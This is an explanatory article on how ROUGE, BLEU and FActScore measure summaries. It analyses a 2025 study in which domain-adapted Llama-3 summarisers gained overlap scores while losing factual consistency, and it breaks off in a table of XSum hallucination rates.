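# Why domain-adapted summarisation models can gain in ROUGE and BLEU while losing factual consistency

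## What ROUGE, BLEU and FActScore measure

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter text that keeps the main content of a longer one, called the source document. The source may be a news article, a court judgment, a hospital patient's notes or a company's annual report. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. These systems compose new sentences, whereas older ones mostly copied sentences from the source.

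A general model can summarise from a prompt alone, but organisations that work with specialised documents often adapt one to their field by training it further on documents paired with summaries. Several studies have found that the adapted models' summaries share more words with summaries written by experts but also contain more statements that the source document does not support. Researchers call an unsupported statement a hallucination, and they call the degree to which the source supports a summary its factual consistency. Scores such as ROUGE and BLEU capture the gain by comparing the summary with an expert's, and scores such as FActScore capture the loss by checking the summary's statements against the source.

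### Reference summaries, fine-tuning and adapters

A reference summary is the text that researchers compare a model's summary with. A person usually wrote it, often for another purpose. In XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each reference is the introductory sentence that the journalist put before the article (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*). *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes, 2025) uses the abstracts of medical research articles as references in one test set and short news digests in another. Most such collections have only one reference per document, although any document has many acceptable summaries.

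Reference summaries also serve as training material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a source document and learns to reproduce its reference summary word by word. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a cross-entropy loss, which *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) gives as the standard objective:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source document, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the words or word pieces of the reference summary, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next one. The loss falls as the model makes the reference more probable. The model uses the source document to predict the reference, but no term in the sum measures whether the source supports the reference or anything the model would write by itself. The word "not" contributes one term to the sum, as "the" does, even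 though it can reverse a sentence's meaning. Maynez and colleagues observe that this objective "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive and produces a full-sized copy for each field. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, kept the original network fixed and inserted small trainable modules, which they called adapters. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they came within 0.4% of the performance of full fine-tuning while adding 3.6% new parameters per task. A widely used later method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

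$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n},\; r \ll \min(m, n)$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The meaning of "adapter" varies. *LoRA* reserves it for the older type of inserted module, while *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library, applies it to any method that trains few parameters and produces a detachable module. Afzal and colleagues, who use the broader sense, attached adapters to Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained less than 1% of the parameters on at most 1,000 examples per dataset. Adaptation with an adapter takes fewer resources and is easier to undo, but the training target doesn't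 change, because the default loss is still the cross-entropy against the reference summary.

### ROUGE

Consider an invented trial of 212 patients, of whom 106 received a drug and 106 a placebo. Nineteen patients in each group died within 30 days, and the trial report, which is the source document, concludes that the drug did not reduce mortality at 30 days. An expert has written a reference summary, and two models have each produced a summary of their own:

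- Reference: "the drug did not reduce mortality at 30 days"
- Summary A: "the drug did reduce mortality at 30 days"
- Summary B: "patients given the drug died just as often"

Summary A reverses the result of the trial. Summary B reports it correctly in other words.

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), proposed a family of scores to stand in for human judges of summaries. Even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, which compared many summarisation systems, would have taken more than 3,000 hours of work. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. The scores count n-grams, that is, runs of $n$ consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Let $S_n$ be the number of n-grams in the model's summary, $G_n$ the number in the reference summary, and $M_n$ the number that the two have in common, where a repeated n-gram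 counts only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

$$P_n = \frac{M_n}{S_n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{M_n}{G_n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

Precision, $P_n$, is the share of the model's summary that also appears in the reference. Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference that the model's summary recovers. Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone and allowed several references. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes that recall may not penalise a summary for being too long, whereas precision favours short summaries that omit relevant details. Many recent papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) does.

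All eight words of Summary A occur in the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 8/8, its recall is 8/9 and its F1 is 0.94. Six of its seven word pairs, all but "did reduce", also occur in the reference, which has eight pairs, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 6/7, its recall is 6/8 and its F1 is 0.80. Summary B shares only the words "the" and "drug" and the pair "the drug" with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 precision is 2/8, its recall is 2/9 and its F1 is 0.24. Its ROUGE-2 precision is 1/7, its recall is 1/8 and its F1 is 0.13.

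ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If $\ell$ is its length, then for a single sentence:

$$P_L = \frac{\ell}{\text{words in the summary}}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\ell}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L}$$

Lin illustrated the purpose of ROUGE-L with the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference, so they receive the same ROUGE-2 score, although the second swaps killer and victim. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. However, sensitivity to word order does not help with Summary A, because deleting "not" leaves the other eight words in the same order. Its ROUGE-L F1 is again 0.94, compared with 0.24 for Summary B.

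The first evidence for ROUGE concerned coverage. Lin correlated ROUGE scores with human judges' scores on data from the 2001 to 2003 conferences. The judges had estimated how much of the content of a human-written reference summary reappeared in the system's summary. A good correlation with their scores supports using ROUGE as a quick, automatic measure of whether a summary covers what a person thought worth covering, but it doesn't show whether that content is correct.

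Papers report different ROUGE variants. Afzal and colleagues report a single figure, the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Calculated from F1 values, it would be 0.89 for Summary A and 0.19 for Summary B. ROUGE scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same variant.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation, where developers needed a quick way to compare successive versions of a system. It is a precision score with two corrections. The first is clipping: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Against the reference in the drug trial, the output "the the the the" would have a word precision of 4/4 without clipping, and with clipping it has 1/4. For each length $n$ the clipped precision is:

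$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count of } g \text{ in the output}}$$

where $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of the output. BLEU usually combines the precisions for $n$ from 1 to 4 in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the length $c$ of the output and the length $r$ of the reference:

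$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The other correction is the penalty, without which a system could raise its precision by stopping early. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, explain that BLEU does not use recall for this purpose because it is unclear what recall should mean with several reference translations at once. They also note that the geometric mean makes the whole score zero if any one of the four precisions is zero, so BLEU for a single sentence can be meaningless. BLEU was designed for a whole test set, with the matches summed over all sentences before the division. Variants for single sentences smooth the counts to avoid the zeros.

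For Summary A, the clipped 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. Their geometric mean is 0.69 and the brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/8} = 0.88$, so unsmoothed BLEU is 0.61. Summary B shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words (reference has 9) | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Matching pairs (reference has 8) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
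| Matching runs of three (reference has 7) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching runs of four (reference has 6) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 words | 2 words |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.61 | 0 |

Two other scores often appear beside ROUGE and BLEU. METEOR, proposed by Banerjee and Lavie, matches single words by exact form, then by stem, then by synonym. It combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight, and lowers the score when matches are scattered. BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) in *BERTScore*, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text by comparing the vectors that a language model assigns to words in context. Both were designed to credit paraphrases that exact matching misses. Under METEOR's original formula, Summary A still scores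 0.89 and Summary B 0.21, because "died just as often" contains no synonym of any single word in the reference.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, started from a different problem, that of long texts which mix true and false statements. A verdict on a whole text, or even on a sentence, is too coarse for these. Sentences by ChatGPT in their data held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their procedure has three steps:

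1. Split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. Check each atomic fact against a chosen knowledge source and label it as supported or not supported.
3. Report the number of supported facts divided by the number of all atomic facts.

For a text $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

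A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answered. In the original study, Min and colleagues selected 183 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, prompted three commercial systems for a biography of each, and had human annotators check the atomic facts against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%.

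Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. A language model splits the text into atomic facts. For each fact, a retrieval program fetches relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model labels the fact true or false based on them. For each of the three systems, the best variant's average score on biographies came within two percentage points of the human score, but its labels for individual facts were less reliable.

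The natural knowledge source for a summary is its source document, so FActScore becomes the share of the summary's atomic facts that the document supports. Retrieval matters less because the checking model can take in a short source whole. Summary A of the drug trial contains one atomic fact, that the drug reduced mortality at 30 days. The source contradicts this, so the summary scores 0 out of 1. Summary B also contains one atomic fact, that patients on the drug died as often as the others. This follows from the nineteen deaths in each group, so the summary scores 1 out of 1.

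FActScore's definition rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps: whether the knowledge source supports a fact is beyond debate, all atomic facts count equally, and the source's contents neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues think biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well. Specialised documents meet them less well. In a discharge summary, a wrong dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong ward number, and a patient's notes may record different diagnoses on different days.

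FActScore also measures precision but not recall. The summary "the trial had 212 patients" would score 1 out of 1 for the drug trial, even though it contains nothing about the drug. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less. They recommend reporting the score with the average number of atomic facts and the share of prompts the model declined.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) sorts factuality metrics into three types. Similarity metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, compare the summary with a reference, while question-answering and entailment metrics check it against the source. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare the answers. Entailment metrics use a model trained to judge whether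 one text follows from another. AlignScore, an entailment metric, splits a long source into segments and uses a trained model to estimate how well the source supports the summary. According to *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), most of these metrics assume that the full source and the summary fit into the checking model together, so length is a practical limit.

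### Consistency with the source and truth in the world

A summary can be consistent with its source but false if it repeats the source's errors. Adding correct information from elsewhere can make a summary inconsistent even though everything in it is true. Min and colleagues deliberately designed FActScore to measure whether statements are supported by a source the user trusts, rather than whether they are true in general.

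This distinction gives two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary saying that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention the trials, although the claim may well be true.

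Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make a better summary, and give the example of an article on the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. The journalist's own summary adds "2016", and so does one of the models. Both additions count as errors when checked against the source alone. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a test of four fact-checking scores, including FActScore, with the source document as the only evidence. The human reference summaries scored 0.052 below the average of five language models, whose summaries tended to follow the source more closely. Part of that gap comes from background knowledge that people added, so it does not prove that people write less truthfully than models.

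There is less reason to assume that an addition is true when a model wrote the summary. In the model-written news summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions the source doesn't support) were factually wrong. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones encode more factual knowledge. Still, someone who reads only the summary can't tell true additions from false ones without looking them up. That is a good reason to treat consistency with the source as the stricter and safer standard in medicine or law.

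### Which texts each score compares

ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore compare the model's summary with the reference summary and do not use the source document. If the trial report had shown that the drug did reduce mortality, Summary A would be correct, but its ROUGE-1 score against the same reference would still be 0.94. FActScore against the source compares the summary with the source document instead. If the expert had mistakenly written "the drug did reduce mortality at 30 days" as the reference, Summary A would score 1.0 on ROUGE and BLEU, but its FActScore would still be 0.

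Overlap with a reference carries some information about factual errors, because a summary that exactly reproduces an accurate reference is also accurate. *SAUCE* (2026), a recent paper on evaluating summaries, therefore slightly overstates the case when it repeats an earlier finding that reference-based metrics measure only whether the right topics are present. Maynez and colleagues found that the model with the best ROUGE scores also wrote the most faithful summaries, but that across summaries ROUGE and BERTScore tracked faithfulness less well than entailment did. One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor. The only summary free of hallucinations had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 66.7 out of 100. Another, in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already become mayor, still scored 45.7 despite getting the party, the first name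 and the event wrong.

Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which similarity scores came closer to other consistency metrics when the researchers compared the summary with the source document instead of a reference. But counting words against the source would not expose Summary A, because the trial report contains all of its words. A score needs both the source document and some way of judging what a sentence asserts to catch a missing "not".

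The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions over a whole test set because ROUGE-1 can penalise rewording much more than a factual error. In the drug trial example, leaving out "not" lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.06, while rewording the sentence lowers it by 0.76. Suppose a general model always writes something like Summary B, with an average ROUGE-1 of 0.24 and every fact supported. Suppose also that, after fine-tuning, it has learned how experts phrase such findings, and it reproduces the reference exactly in nine cases out of ten but drops the "not" in the tenth. Average ROUGE-1 rises to 0.99, while the share of supported facts falls from 100% to 90%.

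## Adapters for science, medicine, law and news compared with a larger model

Afzal and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real summaries from four fields. To help organisations that have no expert-written summaries of their own documents, they trained adapters on public collections of summaries of similar documents, then used them on documents from elsewhere. They compared the adapted Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the unadapted base model and with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

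### Training and test sets

Afzal and colleagues trained adapters on 14 datasets: three of scientific papers, four of medical articles, three of legal documents and four of news. From each dataset they took 1,000 documents with their reference summaries, choosing the shortest to save memory. They trained one adapter per dataset with each of six methods, for a total of 84. The methods were LoRA and three variants of its low-rank idea (AdaLoRA, LoHA and LoKr), plus OFT and (IA)³. OFT applies learned rotations to the weights, and (IA)³ rescales some of the model's internal signals.

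Afzal and colleagues compiled another 100 documents per field for testing. The table gives the average lengths, in tokens (words or word pieces), of the test sets and of the data used to train the adapter they report for each field.

| Field | Test documents | Document | Reference | Adapter's training data | Document | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Scientific papers (ACLSum) | 1,131 | 80 | SciTLDR | 153 | 23 |
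| Medicine | Research articles from the BMJ | 6,059 | 587 | CORD-19 | 2,276 | 247 |
| Law | Court cases from India and the UK | 4,281 | 906 | Multi-LexSum | 10,910 | 309 |
| News | Stories from the last week of 2024 | 509 | 75 | Newsroom | 131 | 29 |

No adapter was trained on any of the test collections, so an adapter could match their reference summaries more closely only by using patterns learned from similar collections, such as typical length, phrasing and choice of content.

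Afzal and colleagues state that all test articles appeared after the release of Llama 3, so its original training cannot have included them. This can't be right for the court cases, which come from a 2022 collection. But the adapted and base models share the same original training, so any earlier exposure would not obviously favour either one.

All models received a prompt written for the field. The medical prompt asked for one paragraph covering the study's objective, background, methods, main conclusions and possible clinical implications. The base model and the 70B model worked from their prompts alone (zero-shot).

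### Scores for the adapters and the two general models

| Field | Model | ROUGE | BLEU | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 8B base model | 0.227 | 0.070 | 0.974 |
| | 70B model | 0.231 | 0.070 | 0.903 |
| | 8B with SciTLDR adapter | 0.275 | 0.111 | 0.949 |
| Medicine | 8B base model | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.959 |
| | 70B model | 0.253 | 0.050 | 0.964 |
| | 8B with CORD-19 adapter | 0.286 | 0.086 | 0.942 |
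| Law | 8B base model | 0.236 | 0.021 | 0.926 |
| | 70B model | 0.216 | 0.019 | 0.912 |
| | 8B with Multi-LexSum adapter | 0.241 | 0.022 | 0.917 |
| News | 8B base model | 0.249 | 0.091 | 0.977 |
| | 70B model | 0.249 | 0.090 | 0.980 |
| | 8B with Newsroom adapter | 0.298 | 0.128 | 0.891 |

The adapted model had the highest ROUGE and BLEU in every field. Compared with the base model, ROUGE rose by about a fifth in science and news and by a tenth in medicine, but by only 2% in law. FActScore was lower than the base model's in all four fields. The share of unsupported atomic facts rose from 2.3% to 10.9% in news, from 2.7% to 5.1% in science, and from 4.1% to 5.8% in medicine. In law, FActScore fell from 0.926 to 0.917, a drop that could be due to chance.

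Compared with the 70B model, the adapted model has a lower FActScore in medicine and news but a higher one in law and science. Its lead in science owes more to the 70B model's weak score, seven points below that of the 8B base model, than to the adapter. Afzal and colleagues don't explain that weak score. The base model is the better comparison for judging an adapter's effect because it differs from the adapted model only in lacking the adapter, whereas the 70B model differs in size and weights.

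Afzal and colleagues describe the results more favourably, writing that FActScore "does not always surpass" the baselines' and that there may be a trade-off in certain cases. But the adapted models' FActScore never surpasses the zero-shot base model's. Some similarity scores also fell slightly, with METEOR dropping from 0.397 to 0.391 in science and BERTScore dropping in news.

Another baseline was the 8B model with two worked examples in its prompt. In medicine and news, its scores stayed close to those of the zero-shot model. In science, ROUGE dropped to 0.121 and FActScore to 0.513, and both also fell sharply in law. ROUGE and FActScore can therefore fall together when a model's output goes badly wrong.

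ROUGE and FActScore were also both low for poor combinations of adapters. Afzal and colleagues merged adapters from different datasets and also tried adapters from other fields. In law, merging a medical and a scientific adapter lowered ROUGE to 0.205 and FActScore to 0.672. In medicine, the three combinations with the lowest ROUGE also had the three lowest FActScores. An overlap metric could have ruled these out. The two scores diverged among the better adapters, which are the ones someone choosing a system has to decide between.

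### How the choice of adapter affected factual consistency

Afzal and colleagues chose the best of the six methods for each dataset by testing the adapters on other documents from the same dataset and combining several scores in a Borda count. A Borda count ranks the methods on each score, awards points for each rank, and selects the method with the most points. They list FActScore among these scores, but the appendix tables behind the rankings contain only ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BLEU and METEOR, all of which measure similarity to the reference.

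FActScore appears to have had no influence on the published rankings. If first place among the six methods earns five points and last place none, the six similarity scores for Newsroom give AdaLoRA 28 points, LoKr 25, LoRA 13, (IA)³ 10, LoHA 8 and OFT 6, which matches the published order. The same calculation reproduces the published orders for SciTLDR and the dataset of arXiv papers. Including FActScore would have added one measure of factual consistency to several closely related measures of similarity.

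Some of the adapters in the main results did not come first in these rankings. The Newsroom adapter uses LoKr and the CORD-19 adapter uses OFT, each of which came second for its dataset. The Multi-LexSum adapter uses LoKr, which came fourth. Afzal and colleagues do not explain why they departed from the rankings. However, each of the four reported adapters has the highest ROUGE and BLEU of the adapters shown for its test set. If they chose the adapters by these test scores, the reported gains in overlap are probably somewhat too large, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

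The results also include a second adapter for each field, trained on a different dataset from that field. The next table shows each adapter's change in ROUGE and FActScore from the base model, in hundredths.

| Field | Reported adapter | ROUGE | FActScore | Second adapter | ROUGE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SciTLDR, AdaLoRA | +4.8 | −2.5 | arXiv, AdaLoRA | +2.2 | −2.3 |
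| Medicine | CORD-19, OFT | +2.8 | −1.7 | PubMed, LoRA | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Law | Multi-LexSum, LoKr | +0.5 | −0.9 | BillSum, AdaLoRA | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| News | Newsroom, LoKr | +4.9 | −8.6 | Multi-News, AdaLoRA | +1.2 | −0.7 |

All eight adapters scored below the base model on FActScore, so the choice of adapter can't fully explain the loss, but it does account for most of it in news and medicine. In news, the Multi-News adapter scored 0.037 lower on ROUGE than the other adapter and 0.079 higher on FActScore. Its FActScore of 0.970 was close to the base model's 0.977, and its ROUGE and BLEU were still higher than those of both general models. In science and law, the choice between the two adapters made almost no difference to FActScore.

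The two news adapters learned from very different references. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) contains 1.3 million summaries written by authors and editors and collected from the search and social media metadata of 38 news publications. The summaries reuse the articles' wording to varying degrees. In the training data that Afzal and colleagues used, they averaged 29 tokens, while those in Multi-News averaged 215. A model that imitates Newsroom has to compress a story into a line or two, and may join or generalise facts in ways the article doesn't support. But the two adapters also used different methods, so the results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. The damage didn't require a large adapter, since LoKr trained about 0.01% of the model's parameters and AdaLoRA 0.67%.

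Afzal and colleagues attribute an adapter's success to the similarity between its training data and the test documents. This fits some of their results, but not the ROUGE scores in news. Multi-News shares 37% of its vocabulary with the news test set and Newsroom only 24%, yet the Newsroom adapter has the higher ROUGE. FActScore is the only metric on which the Multi-News adapter does better.

Researchers still often choose an adaptation method by overlap scores. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi, 2026) compares LoRA, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning by ROUGE, repeating the training with several random seeds. Repeating the training shows whether the ROUGE ranking is stable, but a stable ranking could still favour a method that adds unsupported statements.

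### The effect of summary length

Some of the change in both scores may come from length. With $M$ matching words, $S$ words in the summary and $G$ words in the reference, the formula for ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{S + G}$$

Suppose a general model summarises a news story in 150 words, the reference summary has 60 words, and 30 words match. The model's F1 is 60/210, or 0.29. A 75-word summary with 25 matches has an F1 of 50/135, or 0.37. The shorter summary contains fewer of the reference's words but scores higher because its length is closer to the reference's.

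This could well have happened in science and news, where the reference summaries in the test sets averaged only 80 and 75 tokens. The general models were prompted to write a paragraph covering several points, whereas the SciTLDR and Newsroom adapters were trained on references of 23 and 29 tokens. The slight fall in METEOR in science also supports this, since METEOR gives more weight to recall, and shorter summaries tend to have lower recall.

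Shorter summaries could also lower FActScore without any new errors. One unsupported fact in ten gives a score of 0.9, while one in five gives 0.8. This effect is too weak to explain the news adapter's fall, so the adapter probably did introduce new errors. The share of unsupported facts rose almost fivefold. If the number of errors had not changed, the adapted model's summaries would contain only about a fifth as many facts as the base model's. Such a large cut is hard to reconcile with the rise in METEOR for news from 0.404 to 0.444.

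In medicine and law, length worked in the other direction. The models could write at most 256 tokens, but the references averaged 587 tokens in medicine and 906 in law. Even a flawless summary of 256 tokens could cover only 44% of an average medical reference and 28% of an average legal one. If tokens stand in for words, the highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 is then about 0.61 in medicine and 0.44 in law. The limit affects BLEU more severely, through its brevity penalty:

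$$\text{BP}_{\text{medicine}} = e^{\,1 - 587/256} \approx 0.27, \qquad \text{BP}_{\text{law}} = e^{\,1 - 906/256} \approx 0.08$$

With this penalty, no model could have reached a BLEU much above 0.08 in law. This explains why all the legal BLEU scores lie near 0.02, and it leaves little room for an adapter to show an improvement. The penalty also means that a model could gain overlap in these two fields just by writing up to the limit. The CORD-19 references averaged 247 tokens, so the medical adapter had learned to write summaries of about that length. A longer summary contains more statements, and the last ones may be the least certain.

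The legal adapter's gain depended heavily on the test set. Its own dataset, Multi-LexSum, contains summaries of US civil rights lawsuits, which average 254 tokens in the test portion, just within the limit. On these, the adapter raised the geometric mean of the three ROUGE scores from 0.240 to 0.303, a gain of 0.063. On the Indian and British cases, whose references are more than three times as long, the gain was only 0.005. Most of what the adapter had learned about legal summaries was either specific to Multi-LexSum or undetectable under the limit.

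Afzal and colleagues report neither the length of the models' summaries nor the number of atomic facts in them, so length can't be ruled in or out as an explanation.

Differences in length between training and test documents are a weaker explanation. The Newsroom adapter was trained on articles of 131 tokens and tested on articles of 509, so it had little training in selecting from a longer text. But the increase was larger for the PubMed adapter, from 906 tokens to 6,059, and its FActScore barely fell. The arXiv adapter was trained on papers longer than those in the test, and its FActScore still fell by 0.023.

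### What the experts compared

Afzal and colleagues also asked eight people, two for each field, to compare summaries of 25 documents per field. The medical judges were licensed physicians, and the others were master's students in the relevant subject. They chose the better summary in each pair based on correctness, conciseness and coverage of the source. One comparison was between the base model's zero-shot summary and a summary from a cross-domain adapter, which was trained on data from other fields. The other was between summaries from a cross-domain adapter and a within-domain adapter, which was trained on data from the same field.

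| Field | Cross-domain summary preferred to zero-shot summary | Cross-domain summary equal to or better than within-domain summary |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2% | 12% |
| Medicine | 18% | 40% |
| News | 16% | 10% |
| Law | 10% | 64% |

The experts rarely preferred a cross-domain adapter to the unmodified model. Except in law, they usually preferred the within-domain adapter to the cross-domain one. They never compared a within-domain adapter with zero-shot output, although the study's main claim depends on that comparison. No human judgments therefore directly support the higher ROUGE and BLEU scores in the main results.

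The experts' legal judgments allow an indirect comparison of the zero-shot and within-domain summaries. The zero-shot summary was at least as good as the cross-domain summary in at least 90% of cases, and the cross-domain summary was at least as good as the within-domain summary in 64%. These groups must overlap in at least 54% of cases. If the same cross-domain summary appeared in both comparisons and the experts' preferences were consistent, the zero-shot summary was at least as good as the within-domain summary in more than half of the legal cases, although ROUGE and BLEU slightly favoured the adapter. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 22% in medicine and 10% in science, and no minimum above zero in news, so it doesn't settle the question in those domains.

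The experts' judgments do not consistently agree with FActScore either. In science, the cross-domain adapter with the highest ROUGE had a lower ROUGE than the base model, at 0.197, but about the same FActScore (0.975 against 0.974). If the experts read that adapter's summaries, which Afzal and colleagues do not specify, their near-unanimous preference for the zero-shot summaries agrees with ROUGE but is not reflected in FActScore. In news, the experts mostly preferred the within-domain adapter, although the best cross-domain adapter had a FActScore of 0.956, against 0.891 for Newsroom. They may have valued the within-domain adapter's conciseness and coverage, or missed its errors. Because they gave a single verdict on three criteria, the results can't show which, or how often a summary misstated its source.

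The two judges in each field chose the same summary in 74.5% of cases on average. Some of this agreement could have arisen without careful judging, because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, and two who both leaned towards the same model would agree more often.

An earlier study by the same group did compare fine-tuned models with prompted ones. In *AdaptEval*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning raised the ROUGE score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on scientific papers to more than 25 out of 100, from 20.9 with two examples in the prompt. Two experts also ranked four summaries of each of 25 scientific papers by how well their vocabulary and style suited the field, without knowing which model had written which. They ranked the fine-tuned model's summary first in only 12% of cases, and placed the summary from Llama 2 prompted with two examples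 among the top two in 60%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The 2024 study did not test factual consistency, but it gives some evidence of what fine-tuning changes. The researchers took summaries written by the fine-tuned model and measured the probability that the base model assigned to each successive word. The two models differed mostly on stylistic words rather than the field's vocabulary. This fits the idea that ROUGE can rise because a model imitates the style of the reference summaries. However, the check covered only ten samples, and the experts' ranking suggests that readers did not find the imitated style better.

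### What the FActScore test leaves open

Afzal and colleagues don't specify which knowledge source they used for FActScore, or which models split the summaries into facts and checked them. FActScore originally used Wikipedia, which would be a poor source for news that was a few days old. Given the score of 0.977 for such news, they probably checked the facts against the source articles instead. They are unlikely to have used the 75-token reference summaries, because a general model's summary would very likely include facts that such short texts leave out.

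<br>

The public code for a companion study, *DA-Pred* (Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri, 2025), doesn't resolve this. *DA-Pred* predicts how far a model's scores will drop in a new field, and its code documentation mentions only ROUGE and BERTScore. The uncertainty matters most for medicine, where the articles averaged 6,059 tokens. If the checking model received only part of an article, it would have marked some correct statements as unsupported. Such errors would affect all the models, but they would lower an adapter's score more if its summaries drew on later parts of the article.

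The results also come from one model family and 100 test documents per field, apparently with one training run per adapter, and have no confidence intervals. Other ways of adapting a model may avoid the loss of factual consistency. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), for example, describes changing a model's vocabulary so that the model splits specialised terms into fewer fragments, and reports summaries that are both closer to the references and more faithful.

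## One-sentence news summaries: training on references and training for consistency

Afzal and colleagues report results for eight adapters, each tested in its own field, and the one trained on Newsroom's one- or two-line summaries lost the most factual consistency. Researchers have studied this kind of training in detail on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence reference summaries. Many of these references state things that the articles do not contain, so a model that learns to reproduce them also learns to add details that are not in the source.

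### What the references add to the articles

XSum uses each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source document. A journalist who gives a full name or a date in the introduction doesn't need to repeat it later. The reference can therefore be true and still contain details that are missing from the source document.

To measure how often this happens, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the references for 500 articles and in four models' summaries of the same articles. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three marked.

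| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | – | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 30.0 | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 32.3 | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
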